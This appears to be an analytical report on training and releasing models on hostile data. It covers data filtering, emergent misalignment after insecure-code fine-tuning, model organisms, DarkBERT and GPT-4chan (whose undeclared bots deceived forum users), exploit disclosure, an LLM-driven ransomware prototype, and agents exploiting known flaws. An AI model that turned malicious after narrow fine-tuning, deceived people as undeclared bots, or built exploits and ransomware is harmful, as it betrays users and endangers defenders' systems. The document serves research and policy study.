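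Modules could suit a lab that wants one model for its own analysts and another for the public. The lab would train once on all the data, then delete the security module before release. It would still have to test the public version on actual hacking tasks, before and after fine-tuning. Until someone publishes such tests on a capable coding model, filtering is a sensible precaution against hacking, but a developer should not rely on it alone to justify releasing the weights.

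Even in biology, evidence from real releases is incomplete. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left certain viral genomes out of its training data, and fine-tuning on those genomes later improved some of the model's dangerous abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed.

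### How toxic text can make correction easier

Developers have long removed insults and hate speech from pretraining data, which makes models less toxic. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that one filter removed about 9% of the Pile, a public text collection, and reduced toxic output by about 18%, averaged over several measures. The model also became about 1% worse at identifying toxic text, a small loss in an ability that moderators need.

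Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic text might be useful in training if the developer plans to correct the model afterwards. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the total, and they trained each version twice. As its share rose, the models became better at detecting toxicity, and the researchers could more easily locate the concept of toxicity in the models' internal activity.

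The researchers used the toxic direction for steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from that direction while it writes. Before steering, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. With weak steering, it scored 16.3 and the clean model 36.3, and the two predicted ordinary text about equally well. Strong steering lowered the scores to 2.6 and 19.8 but did more damage to the 4chan model's general language ability. The benefit was greatest with about 10% 4chan text and shrank at higher proportions.

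Other corrections helped less consistently. Training on pairs of better and worse answers left the 4chan model at 27.5 and the clean one at 38.9, while ordinary fine-tuning on good examples left almost no difference between them. When the researchers attacked the steered models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers, the prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. That gap of 15 prompts could easily be chance.

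This result is a good argument against banning all hateful text from pretraining, at least for a developer who runs the model on its own servers. It gives little support for releasing the weights, because steering happens while the model is running. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the steering out and get a model more toxic than one trained on clean text. The experiment used small models and one kind of hostile text, so the 10% figure may not apply to larger models or other kinds of hostile text.

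Li and colleagues benefited from including bad text in training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance*, benefited from excluding it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this apparent contradiction comes from differences in what the text teaches. Toxicity is a tendency that a model can show without any particular knowledge, and a model may need examples of it to learn what to avoid. Making a pathogen requires precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, which is consistent with the suggested explanation but does not prove it.

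The distinction is useful for the forum lab, though its posts contain both kinds of material. A model trained on them learns a manner from the insults and boasting, and learns methods from posts such as a guide to getting past a particular bank's checks. If the lab wants to share a generative model later, it has more reason to cut the guides than the insults.

### Narrow training with broad effects

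Fine-tuning on hostile data can change behaviour unrelated to the data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model's answers to questions on unrelated subjects then sometimes included malicious advice or a stated wish to harm people. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, appeared in about 20% of answers to eight questions they had picked to illustrate it, and in 6% of answers to 48 they had chosen in advance.

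*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in their control experiments, where they trained on secure code or on the same sort of insecure code presented as educational. The flawed code therefore did not cause the change by itself. The model apparently changed because it was trained to supply that code to someone who had not asked for it. A lab that trains on exploits can reduce this risk by presenting each one as an answer to an explicit request, for example from a teacher or tester.

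The effect is real but less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned each open model on insecure code and separately on secure code, then compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentences. Given a sentence about a betrayal of trust, the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code described ending the friendship, and the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

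GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in all four models tested, including GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model of 397 billion parameters, which is consistent with larger models being more prone to the effect. A university lab fine-tuning a model of eight billion parameters on flawed code probably faces little risk.

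The subject of the training data also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned. Part of this result may reflect what the models were taught, since bad medical advice overlaps with test questions about safety and harm. Crime-forum posts resemble reckless advice more than flawed code does, because they openly encourage people to hurt others. The results for code therefore offer the forum lab little reassurance.

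Developers can often avoid misalignment by stopping training sooner. In five of the seven code-training runs that produced misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped before it appeared and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This did not work for training on medical advice, where misalignment appeared much earlier. They could not save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but using a much lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, reduced misalignment by about three-quarters.

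Later training on harmless answers may not fully repair a model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. Models trained this way can pass the standard tests but still misbehave occasionally when a prompt resembles the insecure code data. A lab that fine-tunes on forum posts should therefore also test its model with prompts written like forum posts.

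*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises one explanation: different harmful tasks push a model towards the same internal representation of general misbehaviour because this is easier to learn than a narrow solution. If so, careful pretraining might help. In an experiment that Sophie Kim (2026) describes in *The Open-Weight Problem*, adding stories of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text cut misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. But good pretraining does not seem to protect a model from bad fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Tice and colleagues compared four kinds of pretraining data, and narrow fine-tuning produced emergent misalignment with all of them.

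A model can also lose its safety training without acquiring a malicious character. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that 100 or fewer harmful examples removed most of the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that even an ordinary instruction dataset weakened it. Before anyone else uses a generative model that a lab has fine-tuned on hostile data, the lab should therefore check whether the model now complies with harmful requests and whether it produces harmful ideas unprompted. Labs can skip both checks for a classifier that returns only labels.

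### Models trained to misbehave for study

Some researchers create misaligned models to study. They call them "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. Researchers have used these models to find out when misalignment appears, which internal features accompany it and which repairs work. Developers also fine-tune their own open models on hostile data before release to see what an attacker could achieve.

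Publishing a model organism lets other teams check a result without paying to train the model themselves. The risk added by publishing it depends on what its makers taught it. A model that learned to slip common flaws into code probably has no skill that attackers lack, and anyone with the published training examples and a suitable model can train a similar one. A model organism that learned to write working malware is as dangerous as any other model with that skill, regardless of why it was made.

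The more likely harm from an insecure-code model is that somebody uses it by mistake. It writes fluent code and may behave normally in most conversations, so a programmer who found it in a public collection could take it for an ordinary assistant. Its makers can reduce this risk by putting its purpose in its name, since people copy files without their documentation. They should also list the prompts known to set off the bad behaviour, because a user's own tests could easily miss them.

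## The releases of DarkBERT and GPT-4chan

DarkBERT and GPT-4chan are language models whose developers deliberately trained them on hostile text. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, built GPT-4chan to imitate a hateful message board and let anyone download the model. In 2023 a South Korean team built DarkBERT to help analysts monitor the dark web, and supplies it only to researchers who apply. DarkBERT had the stricter terms even though it could do less harm, since it mainly helps people recognise hostile text rather than generating it as GPT-4chan does.

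### How the DarkBERT team prepared its data

*DarkBERT* (Jin, Jang and colleagues, 2023) came from a team at KAIST, a South Korean university, and S2W, a company that monitors the dark web. The team started from public lists of dark-web addresses and collected about 6.1 million English pages. Their software discarded images and stored only text, because sexual images of children are easy to come across on the dark web.

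The DarkBERT team trained on fewer than a third of the pages it collected. It dropped pages under 500 characters, which were usually error or log-in messages, and pages over 10,000 characters, which were often lists of keywords. This left about 5.4 million pages. Pornography made up 42% of these, while gambling and weapons made up less than 1% each. The team made its largest cut by deleting usable pages at random from the biggest categories, so that the model would not learn mostly from pornography. It also removed duplicates, which made up three-quarters of the hacking text. About 1.7 million pages remained, or 5.83 gigabytes.

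The team then made a copy of this text and masked the email addresses, phone numbers, web and internet addresses, and Bitcoin, Ethereum and Litecoin addresses in it. It also masked any unbroken string of 38 or more characters, which removed most file hashes and some code. The paper's list of masks does not include names, usernames or payment card numbers. A card number has about 16 digits, too few for the long-string rule to catch, so the crime-forum lab would have to add its own rule for card numbers. Names matter too, because, as Hahn points out in *DarkBERT is trained with data from the Dark Web*, the people who write on the dark web may include the politically persecuted as well as fraudsters.

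Jin and colleagues started with RoBERTa, a general model published in 2019 that learns by predicting hidden words, and continued its pretraining on dark-web text. They trained one version on the raw text and another on the masked text, with identical settings. Each took about 15 days on four graphics processors.

### What the dark-web text added

The team compared DarkBERT with RoBERTa and with BERT, an older general model, after training all of them to label pages and posts. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision (the share of a model's alerts that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it finds). The general models' scores are for masked input, and the BERT column gives the better of two versions.

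| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | DarkBERT (raw text) | DarkBERT (masked text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pages by subject | 92.8 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| Finding ransomware leak sites | 70.8 | 44.3 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| Finding noteworthy forum threads | 28.8 | 18.7 | 52.9 | 54.2 |

DarkBERT was only slightly better than a general model at sorting pages by subject in CoDA, a collection of dark-web pages labelled with ten categories such as drugs and hacking. A lab that needs only this kind of sorting has little reason to train a model on dark-web text.

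DarkBERT did much better than the other models at finding leak sites, where ransomware gangs publish files stolen from victims who refuse to pay. It also had a large lead at finding noteworthy threads. For that test, two professional analysts read 1,873 threads from RaidForums, a large hacking forum, and its successors. They picked out 249 that shared confidential company data, people's private information, or serious malware or vulnerabilities. The analysts agreed fairly well with each other, but the task was hard for every model. DarkBERT found only 45% of the noteworthy threads, and 72% of the threads it flagged were noteworthy.

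These leads may exaggerate what the dark-web text contributed. DarkBERT began as a copy of RoBERTa, which beat BERT at classifying pages but did far worse than BERT on the leak-site and thread tasks. RoBERTa may have trained badly on the small datasets for those two tasks, in which case a better-tuned general model would have come closer to DarkBERT.

Masking barely reduced DarkBERT's accuracy. The masked version sorted pages as well as the raw version and did better on leak sites, probably because masking removed meaningless strings. Jin and colleagues think masking hides some useful clues in forum threads, such as a large company's web address, but the masked version still scored slightly higher on those threads. A lab that wants to train a detector on victims' unmasked details should therefore have to show that it needs them.

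DarkBERT can also suggest missing words, which helps analysts learn criminal slang. When the team hid the drug's name in an advertisement for a "Dutch MDMA" pill, DarkBERT suggested words including "pills", "oxy" and "champagne", while a BERT model trained on Reddit discussions of drugs suggested "singer" and "sculptor". On a larger test of drug names, DarkBERT's first ten suggestions were better than the Reddit model's, but its first fifty were worse. The team points out that the test's answer key came mainly from the ordinary web and left out dark-web slang such as "Tesla".

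### How many leak-site alerts would be right

In the leak-site test, the masked version had a precision of 85.2% and a recall of 84.6%. The test had 105 leak pages and 679 others, so DarkBERT found about 89 of the leak pages and raised about 15 false alarms, which is 2.3% of the other pages. In everyday use, about 85% of its alerts would be right only if leak pages were as common on the dark web as in the test.

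Suppose that only one dark-web page in 1,000 belongs to a leak site. Among 100,000 pages there would be 100 leak pages, and DarkBERT would find about 85 of them. It would also raise false alarms on 2.3% of the remaining 99,900 pages, or about 2,300. The share of alerts that were right would be:

85 ÷ (85 + 2,300) ≈ 3.6%

The real share may be higher, because the team deliberately made the test hard. It took the other pages from the categories most easily confused with leak sites, such as hacking and cryptocurrency, and DarkBERT would probably raise fewer false alarms on casino pages. However, the team took up to three pages from each of 54 gangs' sites and does not report keeping each gang's pages together when dividing the data for training and testing. If it split them, DarkBERT may have recognised some gangs by their standard wording and could do less well on a new gang.

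Even if only 3.6% of alerts are correct, an analyst would read about 28 alerts to find each leak page, instead of 1,000 pages. That is much less work if a person checks each alert, but automatically blocking sites or reporting their owners on the same evidence would be reckless. Anyone who publishes a detector should therefore report its false-alarm rate and how common the target was in the test, so that users can repeat this calculation with their own figures.

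### Who can get DarkBERT

Jin and colleagues decided to release only the masked version of the model and to keep the training text private. They report testing it by having it fill in blanks and suggest related words, and finding it infeasible to recover anything sensitive. This was a sensible first check, but they give no figures and do not mention comparing the model's guesses on its training text with its guesses on text it had never seen. Later researchers use that comparison to distinguish memorisation from good guessing.

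On the *DarkBERT* (2023) discussion page at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, one of the developers wrote that they were preparing a consent form to limit access to academic research. According to PromptLayer's summary of the terms, *DarkBERT*, applicants must use an institutional email address and explain their research, and someone reviews each request by hand. The research must be non-profit and follow the code of ethics of the ACM, a computing society, and recipients may not share the model. The *CoDA Dataset* page (Jin, Jang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the team had set similar terms for its labelled pages.

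The licence undermines these terms. DarkBERT's Hugging Face page lists CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that normally lets anyone with a copy share it for non-commercial purposes. If a recipient put DarkBERT online for free and S2W objected on the basis of the form, the recipient could cite the licence in defence. Developers who restrict a model need to make sure that its licence matches its access terms.

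The restriction to non-profit research also prevents many defenders, such as bank fraud teams and small security companies, from using DarkBERT. S2W's *AI Language Model Specialized in Darkweb (DarkBERT)* (2023) describes how the company itself uses the model to find leak sites and threads. The terms may therefore protect S2W's business as well as the public, and an outsider cannot easily tell which mattered more.

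It is hard to see what serious harm the terms prevent. A thief could use a thread detector to find stolen data faster, but thieves already read these forums. DarkBERT is also not a chatbot, although people have mistaken it for one. In *Can I Chat With DarkBERT*, a post on the model's page, Joelprakash04 asked for help getting the model to chat. In August 2023 Dark Reading reported that the seller of FraudGPT, a chatbot for criminals, was preparing another called DarkBERT. The shared name does not show that the seller had the Korean model, which would have been a poor basis for a chatbot anyway.

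The masked model could probably have been released openly after a proper test of whether it reveals names and card numbers. The case for restricting the raw text and the unmasked model is much stronger, since both could expose victims.

### The GPT-4chan bots

Kilcher built GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on a dataset that others had already published. The dataset contains 134.5 million posts made over three and a half years on /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views.

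He then connected the model to a bot that posted on the board without identifying itself, and later added nine more. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that the ten bots wrote 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of all posts on the board. Some users suspected that a government agent or a team of people was behind the posts. Empty posts eventually exposed the bots. Real users often post a picture without any text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but could not add a picture. After Kilcher removed the bots, users kept accusing each other of being bots.

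On 3 June 2022 Kilcher published a video about the project. He also put the model on Hugging Face, released code for running it on a server, and opened a website where anyone could try it, but he did not release the code for the bots. The model's documentation, which Andrey Kurenkov quotes in The Gradient (2022), strongly recommended against using the model in the real world without understanding its behaviour and setting strict limits, but Kilcher had already let it write thousands of unsupervised posts to strangers.

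### Objections to deceiving people

Few critics objected to the training itself. A user called KCramer, in *Decision to Post*, could understand training a model on 4chan and testing it, but not letting it make 30,000 unfiltered posts. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, also saw nothing wrong with making and studying such a model. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement on 21 June condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. They too accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech, for instance to detect it. Later experiments supported this view by showing that some 4chan text in pretraining can make a model's toxicity easier to correct.

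The objection to the bots is much stronger. Oakden-Rayner argued that no ethics board would have let researchers show discriminatory comments to people who had not consented, on a forum with many teenage users. Kilcher called the project a prank and replied that people on /pol/ expect both bots and very bad language. That expectation does not make them willing participants, though it may be relevant to how much the bots changed the board. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought that the posts had reinforced users' opinions and might have pushed somebody over the edge, but nobody seems to have measured either effect.

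A university board would probably have found this case easier to judge than the Linux patch study, because the bots conversed with people and US rules count that as human-subjects research. But Kilcher ran the project for his YouTube channel, so he didn't need a board's approval. He could have learned much of the same without deceiving anyone. According to Kurenkov, the original plan was a paper on whether people could tell the bots from humans. Kilcher could have tested that by asking volunteers to pick out the generated posts from a mix of real and generated ones.

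Deploying undeclared bots would have been deceptive even if Kilcher had trained them on polite text. The hateful posts made the deception more harmful, but a rule against undeclared bots should cover all models. Otherwise a developer could run the same experiment with an ordinary chatbot and claim the rule did not apply.

### Objections to the open download

Kilcher defended the open download by asking Oakden-Rayner for a concrete instance of harm that GPT-4chan had caused and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words could not have caused. He was asking for evidence of marginal risk, and he was right to compare the model with what people already had. But a list of swear words cannot hold a conversation, and his bots had fooled people by replying in context.

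GPT-J, the model Kilcher fine-tuned, is a better comparison. Anyone who knew how to fine-tune a model could have trained it on the same public dataset, so GPT-4chan saved experts some time and computing costs. It helped beginners more. Kurenkov argued that Kilcher had completed several steps for anyone who wanted a hate-speech bot, and Vee (2022) notes in *Automated Trolling* that using the model took only a little technical knowledge. Kilcher replied that posting automatically was still hard, since most websites require accounts and even 4chan had blocked him. His reply is reasonable for large-scale spam, but a harasser can also paste messages by hand.

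The only direct evidence came from an informal test. KCramer prompted the model with harmless tweets four times, and three of the responses were offensive or wild. The model turned one tweet, about climate change, into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. This suggests that the model produced abuse without encouragement, but the test was tiny and KCramer did not try the same tweets on GPT-J. Kilcher could have compared the two models on a few hundred prompts before the release, and the results would have been more useful than anything either side said afterwards.

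He was also asking for examples of harm only three days after the release. People who receive abuse online seldom know which model wrote it, so the lack of examples was weak evidence that the model was safe. It is fairer to expect evidence from the developer, who can test a model before release but cannot get it back once people have downloaded it.

The research value was smaller than Kilcher suggested. He emphasised that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Kurenkov pointed out that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part. A model could therefore improve by losing what it had learned, and training on random text might have raised the score even more. In the written part, a true but irrelevant answer counts as truthful. The result revealed a weakness in the test, but other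 researchers could have checked it without the model being available for public download.

Oakden-Rayner proposed sharing such models the way hospitals share patient data. Applicants would describe their research and sign an agreement. Applicants to MIMIC, a database of hospital records, must also pass a course in research ethics. These terms would have kept the model available for serious study while deterring people who wanted it for a joke. They would be harder to enforce than in medicine, where an applicant usually belongs to a university with a reputation to protect. An independent researcher like Kilcher might have no institution to sign for him.

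### What Hugging Face did

Kilcher had told Hugging Face about the model a few weeks before releasing it. The company was working on gated downloads, which would let developers set conditions for access, but the feature was not ready. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, later wrote that the staff had debated the model at length and decided to keep it. They were satisfied that the documentation warned people about it, and they had disabled the box that let visitors try it on the page.

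After the model had drawn more than 1,000 downloads and much criticism, the company hurriedly introduced the access gate on 7 June and soon afterwards blocked the model altogether. In *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher, posting as ykilcher, offered to accept warnings or registration but worried about a ban on all experiments with humans. The company made the block indefinite because it could find no licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research.

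By then people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times and put copies on the Internet Archive. One user linked to a copy in the discussion where Delangue had announced the gate. Hugging Face told Kilcher not to link to other downloads from the model's page, but let him keep a link to his project website even if that site explained how to get the model. By blocking the model, Hugging Face mainly showed its disapproval and made the model slightly harder to find. A delay before the release would have achieved more, and the company said it should have asked for one.

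No access check can guarantee that everyone who gets a model will use it only for research, since applicants can lie. If Hugging Face required that guarantee for every restricted model, it would have to remove DarkBERT too. It is more practical to ask how much harm a few dishonest applicants would do. With DarkBERT they would probably do very little, but with GPT-4chan they might run a harassment campaign. That risk is a reason for stricter checks, but not clearly a reason to refuse all researchers.

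### Blaming one developer

Dustin Tran, a scientist at Google Brain, opposed the unrestricted deployment but objected to the statement by Liang and Reich. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes him as saying that a letter against a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Liang and Reich acknowledged in the statement that the field had no shared norms for developing and deploying such models, which partly supports his objection. But Kilcher did not need a new norm to know that he was deceiving people, and the signatories condemned the deployment rather than the training.

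Public condemnation may also be a poor deterrent. Kurenkov read the project's online chat and found that the participants had partly expected criticism from AI ethics researchers. He added that controversy benefits a YouTuber. Oakden-Rayner received transphobic abuse for speaking out, and Kilcher condemned the abuse. Her proposal described what a responsible release would look like, so it would have given the next developer more guidance than the statement.

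### Later models trained on 4chan

In February 2025, a developer using the name v2ray released two new 4chan models on Hugging Face, with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. According to *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray built them on open models from Meta and Mistral and trained them mostly on posts from 2023. v2ray thought they would be fun to talk to and could help people study 4chan, and asked users to check the models' answers before posting them anywhere.

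Anyone could download the models without applying for access. In the terms given in *GPT4chan 24B*, v2ray restricts the larger model to "research purposes only" but also asks users to donate their souls. Featherless AI's *GPT4chan 24B* (2025), a page from a company that runs models for other people, lists the same model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The model had 235 downloads in one month, and its files were still on v2ray's *GPT4chan-24B* page about a year after v2ray uploaded them.

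Hugging Face could already gate access to models by this time, so the open release suggests that there was still no general norm of restricting 4chan models. The comparison with GPT-4chan is imperfect because v2ray left /pol/ out of the training data. The new models may produce much less hateful text as a result, and Hugging Face could reasonably have treated them differently. But v2ray did not explain the omission and published no tests of how often the models produce abuse, so users cannot tell how much difference leaving out /pol/ made.

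There are slightly more signs of restraint about deployment. v2ray did not announce any bots and told people to moderate what they posted. v2ray also remarked that nobody had made a serious 4chan model for a long time after Kilcher's. The dispute may have put people off, or they may just have lost interest once the joke had been made.

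## Disclosing exploits and working malware

Security researchers argued about whether to publish individual software flaws long before they had models to release. Under full disclosure, someone who finds a way into an email server publishes everything at once. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes once a patch is out or a deadline has passed. A finder can also withhold some or all of the details indefinitely.

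Full disclosure makes most sense when attackers already know about a flaw or the vendor ignores reports. Users can then protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature, and the vendor can no longer delay a fix. Coordinated disclosure suits most other flaws because it gives users a patch before most attackers learn what to look for, and its deadline keeps some pressure on the vendor. Withholding is easiest to defend when nobody can fix the problem, or when the details would help attackers much more than defenders.

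The choice between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret for a few months depends largely on how soon somebody else will find it and how quickly users can protect themselves. A few months of secrecy does little harm unless somebody else is likely to find the flaw in that time, in which case secrecy mostly keeps users ignorant. AI models have made such rediscovery much more likely.

### The reporting rule at USENIX Security

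USENIX expects authors to report a flaw to whoever is responsible for the software as soon as they discover it. It reasons that publishing early lets attackers strike before a fix exists, and that staying silent leaves users exposed if an attacker finds the same flaw. Authors who want to delay reporting must argue convincingly that waiting is better for users or the public. The conference may reject a paper whose authors neither reported the flaw before submitting nor justified the delay. In 2026 authors also had to state whom they had told and what came of it. When a flaw affects many organisations, USENIX suggests reporting it through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

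The rule sets no date for publication. A team can report a flaw promptly and still use the conference's exemption from artifact sharing to hold back its exploit.

Companies that find many flaws set their own disclosure deadlines, and these are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. The company explained that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It kept a seven-day window for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and will negotiate longer windows for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

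Short deadlines don't guarantee quick repairs. Anthropic said that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still not public, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Extending a deadline reduces the pressure on maintainers, but enforcing this one would have exposed users who had no patch.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was exploiting four previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software. About a week later Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher, posted a proof of concept (code that demonstrates an exploit) that combined two of the flaws. He put it on GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. VICE reported that GitHub removed it within hours, at a time when hackers had broken into at least 30,000 servers in the United States alone. GitHub said its policy prohibited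 exploit code for a recently disclosed flaw under active attack.

Many researchers protested the removal. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* quotes Tavis Ormandy, who regretted that researchers cannot share tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Others accused GitHub of protecting Microsoft's products while leaving up exploits for other companies' software. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, disagreed, saying he had seen GitHub remove code aimed at other products too.

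In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security argued that public exploit code can push organisations to install patches. Other analysts replied that some small organisations lack the staff to do so quickly. Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary proposed that researchers study an exploit privately and publish only the defensive measures they learn from it. This would give defenders much of the benefit, but they could not test a patch against the exploit code.

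Jang had wanted to frighten people into patching, and he accepted the removal. He said his code needed some changes before it would work, but three researchers told The Record, a news site, that they had got it working. State-backed hackers already had their own exploits, so the code would mainly have helped less capable criminals, and removing it probably slowed some of them a little.

GitHub then invited comments on a new policy and published the result in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). The policy expressly permits dual-use research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, and GitHub assumes that people who post it mean well. The policy forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malware to victims or controlling infected machines. If attackers widely abuse a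 piece of research by fetching it from GitHub during a campaign, GitHub may restrict that copy, usually by making people log in to see it, and the owner can appeal.

Jang would have a stronger case for keeping the code up under the new wording. Hackers were attacking Exchange at the time, but the reports do not describe them using GitHub to deliver the exploit. The policy would probably also permit a university lab to post a model that writes exploits. GitHub can notice when thousands of infected machines fetch the same file from its servers, but it cannot see what someone does with a model after downloading it.

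### Ransomware 3.0 and PromptLock

In 2025 a team at New York University built a prototype of ransomware, software that locks or steals a victim's files for money, to test whether a language model could run such an attack without human help. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models anyone can download did so in an isolated test environment. The team wanted defenders to prepare for such attacks and said they had released no usable samples.

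However, the team had uploaded the prototype to the file-scanning service VirusTotal. Researchers at the Slovak security company ESET (2025) found it there, named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. They had not seen it in any attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* reports that ESET learned two days later where it came from. ESET updated its article but maintained that the samples were the first of their kind. This is fair, since a program that encrypts victims' files is ransomware whoever wrote it.

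According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, the team uploaded the program to VirusTotal as part of its final tests, and ESET knew only that it had come from a user in the United States. Md Raz, the lead author, said that no major antivirus product had detected it. The team had withheld scripts, records of requests to the model and other material in case attackers used them, so it was more careful with these than with the program itself. VirusTotal supplies uploaded files to security companies and other customers, which makes uploading a sample a limited form of publication. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that the team had released no samples.

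A label would have prevented most of the confusion. GitHub recommends that people who post harmful research describe it in a disclaimer and give a contact address. The New York team could have included a sentence in the program naming the university, the project and someone to call, which an analyst examining the file would have seen. Criminals could copy such a label to make their malware look harmless, so an analyst should confirm it with the university.

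The team could also have sent the file's hash to antivirus companies in confidence before uploading the file. The companies would have learned where the file came from, as they would from a label, but they could also have blocked it. Testing against offline copies of antivirus products would have avoided the upload.

The confusion did little damage, and Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" because it got defenders talking about the threat. But the risk is greater for a lab that trains a model to write malware. If the lab used VirusTotal to check how often antivirus products catch the model's programs, it could send out hundreds of new, unlabelled ones in an afternoon.

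### The prompts that OpenAI wanted withheld

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) is a small study that raised the question of whether to publish instructions for a model that can attack software. The study tested GPT-4 on 15 flaws that were already public but that many systems might not have patched. GPT-4 had ordinary tools, such as a web browser and a terminal, and the public description of each flaw. On isolated copies of the software, it exploited 87% of the flaws in at least one of five attempts, and 40% of single attempts succeeded. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only 7%, so it was much better at using a known flaw than at finding one.

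The team told OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI asked the team not to release its prompts, and the team agreed to supply them only on request. This was a reasonable precaution at the time, because only one of the tested models could do the task and OpenAI ran that model on its own servers, where it could look for misuse. But the agent took just 91 lines of code, so a competent programmer could probably have written a substitute, and withholding the prompts mainly hindered people with less skill.

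Secrecy also made conflicting results harder to explain. A rival team had reported much weaker results, and Fang and colleagues could only guess that the prompts explained the difference, because that team had not published its agent either.

### What public models can now do

Withholding those prompts no longer protects anyone. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from public descriptions, as GPT-4 did, and produces working demonstrations. Across two benchmarks containing 617 flaws in total, it succeeded on 82.9% of the flaws in one and 54.3% in the other.

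Models can also build an exploit from a patch, because the patch reveals where the flaw was. In 2020 the security company Mandiant found that 16 of 25 known flaws had taken attackers a month or more to exploit. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had supplied only to selected defenders, built its first working exploit in under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. With its safeguards switched off, Opus 4.8, a public model, built two. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had typically published these fixes 19 days before users received them.

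These tests used the engine on its own, but a later experiment attacked the whole browser. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM 5.3, an open-weights model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Working from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, the model broke into six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 of computing each. A visit to a web page was enough to let an attacker read the user's files. The Russian news report *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) adds that Mozilla fixed the flaw after the researchers notified it, and that a similar attack on Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of spending.

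Models still fail on many targets. *ReproBench* (2026) tested five models on 30 flaws without giving them a prepared copy of the affected software. The models scored close to full marks on the real target in only 11 of the 150 combinations of model and flaw.

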